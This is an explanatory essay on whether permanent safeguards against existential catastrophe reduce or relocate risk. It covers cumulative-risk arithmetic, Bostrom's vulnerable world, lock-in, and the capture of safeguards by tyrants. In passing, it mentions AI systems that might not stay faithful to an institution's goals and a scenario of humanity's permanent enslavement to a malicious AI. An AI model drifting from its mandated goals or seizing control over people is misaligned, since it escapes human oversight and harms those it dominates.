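# Permanent safeguards as a source of risk: capture, misinterpretation and brittle failure

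## Cumulative risk and the case for permanent safeguards

A permanent safeguard is a rule, institution or technology meant to prevent some catastrophe for as long as civilisation lasts. Proposals for them come mostly from people who study existential risk, which includes human extinction and other disasters that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A country can write better banking law after a banking crisis, but nobody can correct mistakes after an extinction, so prevention has to work every time. Many of these writers would rather it did not depend on each new generation remembering why it matters.

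The obvious objection to a permanent safeguard is that it can itself go wrong in any century for as long as the danger lasts. The wrong people can take it over, officials can misread it in good faith, or it can hold for ages and then fail suddenly. Whether permanence is worth that risk depends partly on arithmetic, which starts with the danger in the absence of any safeguard.

### How a repeated risk adds up

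Per-century risk is the chance that an event happens in a given century, provided it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over many centuries. If the per-century risk is r and stays the same, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − r and the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − r)^N. Cumulative risk is whatever is left over:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

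The philosopher David Thorstad uses this formula in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), where he calls r "period risk".

The estimate most often used in this calculation comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* compares this to Russian roulette, which has the same odds. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving one century would be 83% and the chance of surviving ten would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The cumulative risk over a thousand years would therefore be about 84%. Jebari and Adler (2025) do the same calculation in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. By the end of the fourth century, catastrophe would already be slightly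 more likely than not.

The chances of surviving each century have to be multiplied, because the risk in the seventh century applies only to worlds that survived the sixth. Adding ten one-in-six risks would give 167%. Modellers often prefer to use hazard rates, which can be added. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, gives an example with a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes a total hazard of 0.12. A total hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 11%. Ord's one in six corresponds to a hazard of roughly 0.18 a century, or 1.82 over ten centuries, which again gives a probability of 84%.

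| Constant per-century risk | Cumulative risk after 1 century | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 17% | 84% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays constant, catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually, however small the risk. Dividing the risk by ten only makes the expected time before catastrophe about ten times longer.

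Ord's estimate covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can ever escape, as the passages from his book in *What is existential security* show. Jebari and Adler label their 84% "extinction risk", but the figure for extinction alone would be lower. The formula still works for the broader category, because an unrecoverable collapse, like extinction, is an absorbing state, one that is never left once entered. One in six is also one person's considered judgement, with no track record of past extinctions behind it. Other guesses are similar. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100.

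The assumption that the risk stays constant is shakier. Nobody knows that the risk in the year 2900 will resemble the risk now, and uncertainty about the rate matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk will always be one in six per century and gives a 10% chance to its always being 0.1%. They should put the chance of surviving a hundred centuries at about 9%, nearly all of it from the possibility they thought unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead making a similar point. He thinks that, given how little anyone knows, it is overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity lasting a full billion years.

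### What one safe century is worth

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) uses a model proposed by Ord to argue that if people take the one-in-six risk seriously and spend a hundred years doing everything they can to reduce it, they gain less than one might think.

The model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk per century, r, stays constant unless somebody acts, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …, which sums to v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth five centuries at a risk of one in six and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

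If this century's risk were removed completely and every later century's risk stayed the same, people would get this century for certain, worth v, and then face the same prospects as before, worth 5v. The total would rise from 5v to 6v, so eliminating a one-in-six risk of extinction this century is worth one extra century. Removing only a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f times v.

Oddly, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r, the risk per century. Halving a risk of 20% has the same value as halving a risk of 2%. With a higher risk, there is more danger to remove, but the expected future is shorter in the same proportion because the risk recurs every century. Thorstad tries letting the value of a century grow over time, which makes reducing risk more valuable, though not by much if risk is high. At 20% per century, removing a tenth of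 this century's risk is worth half as much as this century under linear growth and four and a half times as much under quadratic growth.

Thorstad means this as a deflationary result. His target is the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, and he thinks that people who believe risk is very high are the ones least entitled to make it. But the same algebra also tells anyone who wants a long future what they would have to obtain. Bringing the risk to zero for N centuries is worth N times v, so a temporary fix is worth about as long as it lasts. Cutting the risk in every century at once does better. With a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five ninths of a century, a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, and as the cut approaches 100% the value grows without limit. (Thorstad adds that he knows of no proposed intervention that could achieve the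 last of these.)

The model also allows for a middle case, the "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then falls permanently to a low level. Surviving the high-risk period is then worth a lot because a long future lies beyond it. If that period lasts two centuries at 20% risk per century and the risk afterwards is 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. If it lasts fifty centuries, the figure falls to a tenth of a century.

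Permanent safeguards are attractive because even a small risk adds up over many centuries. Ord asks for "lasting safeguards" that would defend humanity over the long term, in addition to work on immediate threats. He wants the risk to keep falling, but he considers zero risk an impossible target and suspects that trying to reach it could do harm. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last a hundred centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is a little over 90%, however many centuries pass. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, since a single achievement, such as an institution that manages existential risks, can lower the risk in many later centuries without new effort each time.

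Thorstad doubts that last step. He grants that people might found international institutions to reduce existential risk and that these might last several centuries, but he is skeptical that they would last millions of years. A very long future requires risk to stay tiny over such spans. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving a billion years requires a per-century risk of less than two in a million. So the disagreement is largely about whether anything people could build now would lower risk durably enough to matter.

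### Why some expect the danger to need a lasting answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known reason not to count on risk falling by itself. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

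Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. That is well short of extinction, and much of the damage would be recoverable, so a measure that prevents devastation in his sense does not necessarily do much to reduce existential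 risk in Ord's sense.

Bostrom proposes remedies for two gaps, in preventive policing and in global governance. Preventive policing is his remedy for a black ball that any individual can use. If one person in a million would use it, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and deterrence won't stop them because they don't mind the consequences. States would have to watch everybody closely enough to intercept an attack in preparation. Bostrom imagines every citizen wearing a device with cameras and microphones round the neck, with AI screening the feed and human officers reviewing whatever looks suspicious. Global governance would have to be strong enough to stop states from using a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. He describes an order to dismantle all nuclear weapons, with inspections intrusive enough to guarantee that nobody builds them again.

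Such safeguards would have to last as long as the vulnerability does, which is until somebody finds an affordable protection or people lose the ability to build the weapon. If neither happens, Bostrom calls the world "permanently vulnerable", and the safeguard has to be permanent too. If a defence against a dangerous invention turns up after sixty years, sixty years of vigilance are enough. Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on his remedies, which include a world government, and he warns that the wrong ideology or interest group might take over such a government.

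Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the point more bluntly. It notes that many groups would agree that some catastrophic outcomes should not happen "even once", such as the use of weapons powerful enough to make civilisation collapse. If even one occurrence is unacceptable, a ban that lapses after 9,900 years has failed, and it is natural to want a ban that cannot lapse.

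Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this observation about what people might come to want while listing reasons why somebody might build a very stable institution. Their main argument is that somebody could build one, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can do at least as well and as cheaply. An institution could then store a detailed account of its goals digitally, with error correction and many copies, and hand its work to AI systems that do not age, retire or develop other ambitions. If it also had most of the world's economic and military power behind it, they think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are more confident that the goals could be preserved than that the AI systems would stay faithful to them. If they are right, Thorstad's doubt about institutions lasting millions of years loses much of its force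 in a world with AGI. Thorstad sets aside, as too large for his paper, the possibility that AI might bring the time of perils to an end.

They also recognize that the same methods would preserve a bad goal just as well as a good one, and they list permanent bad values among the things people might want to prevent for ever. A permanent safeguard could therefore be used to stop anyone from making bad values permanent.

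Jebari and Adler describe a less technological route to a lasting drop in risk. Drawing on theories of international relations, they argue that the time of perils has a natural end in a "world system of governance". This is a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes with an authority its members see as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a looser union modeled on the European Union.

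They argue that such a system would lower extinction risk by making war between great powers less likely, ending the arms races in which those powers build dangerous things carelessly, and solving problems that need everyone's cooperation, such as the response to a pandemic. Thorstad had considered global unity and found it too weak, since a world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as a large country already does. They reply that unity would work mainly by removing rivalry, and that the number of people a government cares about matters little. That seems right, but it gives only the direction of the effect, and they say its size is difficult to predict.

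A hypothetical example shows how much survival depends on how long the system lasts. Suppose the system takes two centuries to arrive, which is the political scientist Alexander Wendt's guess for a world state, and the risk per century is one in six until then and 1% afterwards. The chance of surviving the first twelve centuries is 63%, compared with 11% if the risk stays at one in six. If the system collapses after five centuries and the risk returns to one in six, the chance is 27%.

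Jebari and Adler recognize that they need stability, and their evidence for it is that several theorists expect it. Wendt thinks only a world state can guarantee every person and nation the recognition they want, so any other arrangement eventually breaks down. Francis Fukuyama thinks liberal democracy has no serious rival. These are predictions about a kind of institution that has never existed, and rival scholars disagree with them. John Mearsheimer, whom Jebari and Adler discuss, doubts that such a system can form at all. Jebari and Adler are suitably modest in concluding that their argument supports the view that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, are survivable, and they do not extend it to a billion years.

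### What sort of thing a safeguard is

The proposals so far include rules, institutions and technologies, which last in different ways. A ban on a class of weapons is a rule, and it has effects only while people interpret and enforce it. An inspectorate that checks whether states are keeping the ban is an institution, with staff, a budget and some discretion, and its members can change their minds or their loyalties. A system for deflecting asteroids is a technology, which needs maintenance and does what its operators direct it to do. Most serious proposals combine these types. Bostrom's plan for nuclear weapons has a prohibition and an inspection regime. He mentions as an alternative that the global authority might keep some warheads to guard against cheating, which would add a rather dangerous technology.

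Entrenchment means making a rule hard or impossible to change or remove. A law that any parliament can repeal by simple majority is not entrenched, one that takes a three-quarters vote to repeal is somewhat entrenched, and one that no procedure can change or repeal is as entrenched as its wording can make it. Institutions and technologies can also be entrenched, in a looser sense, if nobody can abolish them or switch them off.

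Lock-in means that some feature of the world becomes very likely to last for a very long time. People can confuse it with entrenchment because the two often occur together. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account, there is real uncertainty before a lock-in about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They count extinction as a lock-in, although nobody entrenched anything. Entrenchment can also fail to produce lock-in, as when a constitution forbids all amendment but disappears in a coup ten years later. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can grow into lock-in. For example, the leaders of a world government might secure their power for a while and use that time to secure it for longer. A safeguard that is not permanent at first may therefore become so.

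### A rule with "always" in it

Politicians as well as philosophers now propose permanent rules for AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His reason, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was that AI may be approaching the point where it can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

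Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

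In the terms above, the principle is a rule, and the independent checks would need an institution of some kind. The word "always" shows that the principle is meant to be permanent. But it is not entrenched by the announcement, which contains no penalty for a state that breaks the principle, no procedure for amending it, and no test of what counts as control.

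## How a safeguard's own failure rate changes the total risk

A rule meant to hold "always" has to hold in every century, and the main objection to permanent safeguards starts from there. It goes like this:

1. Every safeguard has some chance of failing in any given century.
2. That chance never falls to zero.
3. If the safeguard is permanent, people run that chance again in every century to come.
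4. So the chance that the safeguard fails at some point approaches certainty.

The conclusion that a permanent safeguard only moves risk from the catastrophe to the safeguard itself doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, though each step looks hard to deny. Even if it did, people would not necessarily be better off without the safeguard.

### Testing the premises

Every safeguard can fail. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that random events threaten anything finite, and their examples include a person's body spontaneously collapsing into a black hole. Risks like that are far too small to matter over any period people could plan for. The objection to permanent safeguards holds only if they have a realistic chance of failing, say a few in a thousand per century.

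A safeguard adds a new risk only if it can fail in a way that leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, such as capture that nobody can reverse or a sudden collapse that nobody is prepared for. If a weapons ban lapses because governments lose interest, the old danger comes back, but people are roughly where they would have been without the ban.

The claim that the chance of failure "never falls to zero" is ambiguous. It could mean that there is some chance of failure in every century, which is almost certainly true, or that the chance always stays above some fixed level, which is much more contentious. The argument depends on something close to the second claim. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works through the mathematics for anything that might last forever, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive. If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, there is a real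 chance of surviving forever even though every year carries some danger, as in Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century.

Eventual failure is certain only if the total hazard over time grows without limit. If the total levels off, some of the population never fails. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, mentions the usual name for that share, the "cure fraction".

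Step 4 therefore works only if the failure rate doesn't fall, or falls slowly, and people are sure of this. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will fall quickly enough to make failure unlikely can't put the chance of eventual failure much above 90%.

A permanent safeguard has more centuries in which to fail, but a world without one also faces the baseline risk every century, and its cumulative risk approaches certainty too. Showing that a safeguard will eventually fail therefore tells us very little about whether it reduces total risk. The useful comparison is between the risks a world faces over the centuries with the safeguard and without it.

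### Adding up the competing risks

A world with a permanent safeguard can end badly in three main ways. The catastrophe can happen despite the safeguard (the residual risk), somebody can capture the safeguard for good, or it can fail brittly. Statisticians call these competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the others. Their hazard rates add, and when the per-century probabilities are small, their sum is nearly equal to the total risk per century. Misinterpretation doesn't need a separate term, because it causes harm through these three outcomes. Officials who misread a rule may let the danger through, hand power to the wrong people or leave the system close to collapse.

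A world without the safeguard faces the baseline risk. It also faces some risk of permanent tyranny, since a dictator could take over the world without the help of any safeguard. If the rates are constant, the safeguard gives a longer expected future when

residual risk + capture risk + brittle-failure risk < baseline risk + capture risk that exists anyway

This counts every failure as an end and treats all ends as equally bad, although many people would prefer some of them to others.

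Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard has a residual risk of 0.1% per century, a capture risk of 1% and a brittle-failure risk of 0.5%, for a total of 1.6%. For simplicity, assume there is no capture risk without the safeguard.

| World | Total risk per century | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Average length of future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, baseline one in six | 16.7% | about one in 80 million | 6 centuries |
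| With the safeguard | 1.6% | 20% | 63 centuries |
| No safeguard, baseline 1% | 1% | 37% | 100 centuries |

The safeguard is much better than having none if the baseline risk is one in six, even though it will almost certainly fail eventually, but it does more harm than good if the baseline risk is 1%.

If a hundred worlds adopted the safeguard, then after a hundred centuries about 20 would still be going, 50 would have ended in capture, 25 in brittle failure and 5 in the catastrophe the safeguard was meant to prevent. Of a hundred worlds with a 1% baseline risk per century and no safeguard, about 37 would still be going and 63 would be extinct. The safeguard would cut extinctions from 63 to 5 but raise the total number of bad endings from 63 to 80. This is what people mean when they say a safeguard relocates risk.

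If the risk of capture without the safeguard is above 0.6% per century, the world with the 1% baseline has a total risk above 1.6%, and the safeguard is worth having after all. But the safeguard may well increase the risk of capture, because it gives tyrants something to capture. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that the monitoring and enforcement needed against other global risks could concentrate power that totalitarians might then seize. It doesn't consider a lasting totalitarian regime particularly likely, but even a 1% risk per century is large in this calculation.

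A permanent safeguard does the most harm when the danger it guards against goes away. Suppose the baseline risk is one in six per century for five centuries and then falls to 0.1% because somebody invents a cheap defence. With no safeguard, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 37%. If people use the safeguard for the first five centuries and then abolish it, the chance is 84%. If they keep it forever, the chance is only 20%, because they run a 1.5% risk of capture or brittle failure each century for another 95 centuries and gain nothing from it. So people who think humanity is in a short time of perils have strong reasons both to want a safeguard and to make sure somebody can abolish it later.

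### What happens if the failure rate falls

The calculation so far keeps the 1.6% rate constant for a hundred centuries. The next table shows what happens to the safeguarded world if the rate changes.

| How the 1.6% changes | Chance of no failure in 100 centuries | In 1,000 centuries | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 20% | about one in 10 million | 0 |
| Capture and brittle-failure risk halve every century, residual risk stays at 0.1% | 88% | 36% | 0 |
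| It is 1.6% in the first century, half that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 92% | 89% | 0 |
| It halves every century | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If the failure rate halves every century, nearly all the danger lies in the first few centuries. Eubanks measures the total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If each period's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous period's, the total is 1/(1 − b) periods. With halving, b is 0.5, so the whole future is as dangerous as two centuries at 1.6%, and the chance of never failing is about 97%.

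One constant risk is enough to prevent this. In the second row, people steadily get better at preventing capture and brittle failure but cannot reduce the last 0.1%, and after a thousand centuries they have probably failed. Eubanks's example of such a risk is a giant comet hitting the planet.

The third row is a borderline case. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is time, and show that the total risk stays finite only if α is greater than 1. In the third row α is exactly 1, so failure is certain eventually. But the chance of survival would take more than a billion billion centuries to fall to a half, and there might be nothing left to protect by then. In practice, the failure rate over the first few hundred centuries can matter much more than whether failure is certain eventually.

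The claim that a permanent safeguard relocates risk is therefore a claim about how its failure rate changes over time. If the rate stays constant, the safeguard can still reduce the total risk, as it does against a baseline of one in six, but it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the rate falls fast enough, the safeguard permanently removes most of the risk.

### What could make it fall

Keeping spare copies can lower a safeguard's failure rate. If each copy has a chance µ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all N copies in the same period is µ^N. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies has to grow only logarithmically over time to have a real chance of lasting forever, provided that people replace any copy they lose. Suppose a safeguard starts with one copy that has a 1.6% chance of failing per century, and people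 add another copy after ten centuries, another after a hundred, another after a thousand, and so on. The chance that all the copies ever fail in the same century is then about 17%.

It is hard to make copies of a safeguard fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect "common-mode" risks, which affect every copy, to dominate in practice, and say that adding copies stops helping beyond a certain point. For example, three inspectorates that answer to the same government and rely on the same AI model could easily fail together.

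Backup safeguards help when others stop working, but they don't necessarily help when one is captured and works for the wrong person. Suppose each of three inspectorates has an independent 1% chance of capture per century. If a tyrant would have to capture all three, the risk is one in a million. If capturing any one is enough, the risk is about 3%, which is higher than with a single inspectorate. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that aims for the lower risk by requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction. However, any one authority could then also block the use of a weapon in a real emergency, which might raise the residual risk.

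According to Eubanks, species survive by being many, but anything that exists only once, such as a world government, has to survive by being smart. It must keep getting better at foreseeing threats, because it has no copies whose deaths it could learn from. Eubanks argues that this strategy runs into trouble if the thing can modify itself, and relates the trouble to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop (the halting problem).

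Failure rates fall when people notice and correct mistakes, but an entrenched rule is hard to correct. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), wants regulators to build learning into rules so that the rules adjust over time. If nobody can adjust a safeguard, its failure rate probably won't fall by much and may rise as the world changes. But people who can adjust it can also make it worse. An institution that could revise its methods but not its purpose might avoid this dilemma, though somebody would still have to decide whether a given change affected its methods or its purpose.

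Economic growth might also reduce risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which consumption creates existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under certain assumptions, the risk falls exponentially and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument that the time of perils will end, but doubts that it works. The model assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, and new safety technologies may bring risks of their own. The second problem is more serious for permanent safeguards, because spending more on safety might then raise one of the risks on the left-hand side of the inequality.

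### Risk versus risk

Regulators have long dealt with smaller versions of this problem. The standard work on it is *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by Graham and Wiener. They call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk", and any danger the policy creates or increases a "countervailing risk". For a permanent safeguard, extinction is the target risk, and capture and brittle failure are countervailing risks. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), sets out the four types of countervailing risk, which depend on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

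| Type | New harm | Who bears it | Example from ordinary policy | Possible example for a permanent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | Fuel-economy rules make driving cheaper, so people drive more | People trust the safeguard and take fewer precautions of their own |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | Less chlorine in drinking water means less cancer but more waterborne disease | The generation that escapes extinction lives under a tyranny |
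| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different people | Airbags save adults but kill some children | The safeguard postpones a catastrophe to a later generation |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different people | Cleaning up toxic waste protects residents but injures workers | A later generation lives under a safeguard that tyrants have captured |

A safeguard can create a large risk of its own even when it is a good policy. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) reports US government figures on airbags. Since their introduction in the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved far more people than they killed, but the case for passenger-side airbags was much weaker.

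Wiener adds that the injury risk to a worker cleaning up toxic waste should count only to the extent that it exceeds the risk in the job the worker would otherwise have had. Likewise, only the capture risk that a permanent safeguard adds should count against it, so the capture risk that would exist anyway belongs on the other side of the inequality.

Wiener rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules for regulators, and thinks they should try to reduce total risk as much as possible. He is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm overall, though he admits that this is difficult to test. His view is a reason not to treat the risks that safeguards add as a general case against them. But people can repeal an ordinary regulation if they get it wrong, and they may never be able to do that with a permanent safeguard, so the record of ordinary regulation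 is only mildly reassuring.

Graham and Wiener think regulators often neglect countervailing risks, the new risks created by their own protective measures, especially when the harm falls outside their mandate or on people with no say in the decision. Permanent safeguards look like an extreme case, because most of the people a failure would harm are not alive yet and the designers' mandate is to prevent extinction.

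One remedy might be to have a single authority weigh all the risks together. Graham and Wiener reject this, and call an agency with the power to decide every such trade-off a "physician king". Esty thinks they are too timid and would prefer a small central group of experts. He may be right about ordinary health regulation. For a permanent global safeguard, though, an authority powerful enough to weigh every risk would be an attractive target for capture, so centralising the decision could increase one of the risks it was supposed to weigh.

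### Counting permanent tyranny once

It is easy to get the inequality wrong by counting the same risk twice. Existential risk includes permanent disasters other than extinction, such as Jebari and Adler's example of humanity's permanent enslavement to a malicious AI. An estimate of existential risk may therefore already include much of the capture risk that would exist without the safeguard.

Suppose somebody estimates the existential risk without a safeguard at 1.2% per century, including a 0.5% risk of permanent tyranny. With the safeguard in the example, the total risk is 1.6%, so adopting it would increase the risk. If they forget that the first estimate already includes tyranny and add another 0.5% for it, the risk without the safeguard comes to 1.7%, and the safeguard appears to reduce the risk.

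If an estimate of the existential risk remaining with a safeguard in place already includes the chance that someone captures it, adding a separate capture risk counts that chance twice and makes the safeguard look worse than it is.

To avoid both mistakes, people need to estimate the risks of extinction and permanent tyranny separately, with and without the safeguard. Ord's one-in-six estimate is hard to use this way because he breaks it down by cause, such as one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten thousand for natural disasters, without showing how much of the total is the risk of tyranny.

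## Capture: how a safeguard comes to serve someone else's ends

A safeguard is captured when the people or systems controlling it use it for ends other than its purpose. This can happen because outsiders seize it, or because the officials in charge, or the people who gradually succeed them, come to want something else.

### How protection becomes a prize

Suppose governments set up an inspectorate to enforce a permanent ban on engineering deadly viruses. It would need to monitor every laboratory in the world and stop anyone who breaks the ban, even if a government is protecting them. Those powers have many other uses. Inspectors who can read any biologist's email can also read any journalist's, and a force strong enough to close a laboratory against a state's wishes could probably close a newspaper or a parliament. Technological safeguards have the same problem, since a system that can push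 an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

The founders worry that later governments will get tired of paying for inspectors, or will want to cheat, so they entrench the inspectorate so that no vote can dissolve it or cut its budget. That protects it from careless governments but also makes it more worth capturing. Whoever captures an agency may get five years' use out of it if the next government can abolish it, but a century's if nobody can, so it makes sense to put far more money and patience into capturing an entrenched one. Entrenchment can also make capture harder if it covers how the inspectorate chooses its leaders, but a ban on abolishing the inspectorate does not by itself determine who runs it.

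A powerful state might then bribe or threaten a majority of the board. A political movement might fill vacancies with its supporters over twenty years. Or the inspectors might sincerely come to believe that some group of dissidents is as dangerous as a virus. Much of the work would go on as before, so it could take people a while to notice. When they did, the clause that stopped careless governments from abolishing the inspectorate would also prevent them from abolishing it.

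Bostrom warns that the global governance he proposes could create a world order with a "single point of failure", because a regime that captured a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to run things. Watching everyone on Earth with the surveillance he describes could cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Since states might have only hours or days of warning of a dangerous discovery, they would have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

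Bostrom gives two reasons why the risk might still be acceptable. First, designers could require several independent parties to give permission before the system would operate, and could show each official only the information needed for that official's decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, and so reduce the total risk of tyranny.

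That is the right comparison, but it assumes that the careful system would survive the panic. If a frightened government could take over the system and drop the permissions, it would already have the cameras in place because the system was built early.

### Why totalitarian states have ended so far

If tyrannies always collapsed after a few decades, capture would be terrible for the people living through it but would not permanently ruin anyone's prospects. The economist Bryan Caplan considers whether they would in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He focuses on totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's, which try to control nearly all of life. Ordinary authoritarian governments have generally lasted longer than totalitarian ones.

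Hitler lost a war that he had chosen to start, and Caplan thinks he would otherwise have ruled until he died, as Stalin and Mao did. In the Soviet Union and China, totalitarian rule weakened under the leaders who came next. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev. He began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping turned China into a milder dictatorship with a freer economy.

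Caplan argues that communist systems fell apart because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve them, not because the systems didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

Caplan attributes this loss of will mainly to the existence of richer and happier neighbouring countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could avoid this by shutting out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but it would then learn less and grow more slowly until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

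A totalitarian world state would not have to choose, because its officials would have no richer country to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that might weaken the regime". He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, though one of them could always liberalise.

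Caplan puts a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. The estimate excludes regimes that last only a few centuries, cover only part of the world, or begin more than a thousand years from now. He also gives the estimates he would make if he learned certain things about the future. The last column of the table converts his figures into the constant per-century risk that would produce them.

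| What happens during the next 1,000 years | Caplan's probability | Equivalent per-century risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further known | 5% | 0.5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% | 2.8% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% | 0.3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% | 1.0% |

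The 2.8% is probably too low for a world state, because it spreads the risk over a thousand years and the state would exist for only some of them. If the countries united halfway through, the risk would be about 5.6% in each remaining century. That is several times the 1% capture risk in the earlier invented example, but about a third of Ord's one in six. Someone who accepted both Ord's figure and Caplan's could still want a world government if it removed most of the other dangers.

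Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he doubts that the dangers are usually so large, and thinks that people who call for the world to unite against some threat should consider whether unification is the greater threat. Much of his disagreement with the advocates of strong safeguards is therefore about how large the risk would be without such safeguards.

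His numbers are guesses, as he says, and in a 2008 post on Econlib he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His theory of how totalitarian regimes end rests mainly on two cases, the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and China after Mao's. Unification itself may not explain the whole gap between 0.1% and 25%, because whatever pushed every country into one state might also favour tyranny. Still, the argument about missing rivals seems sound and does not depend on the exact figures.

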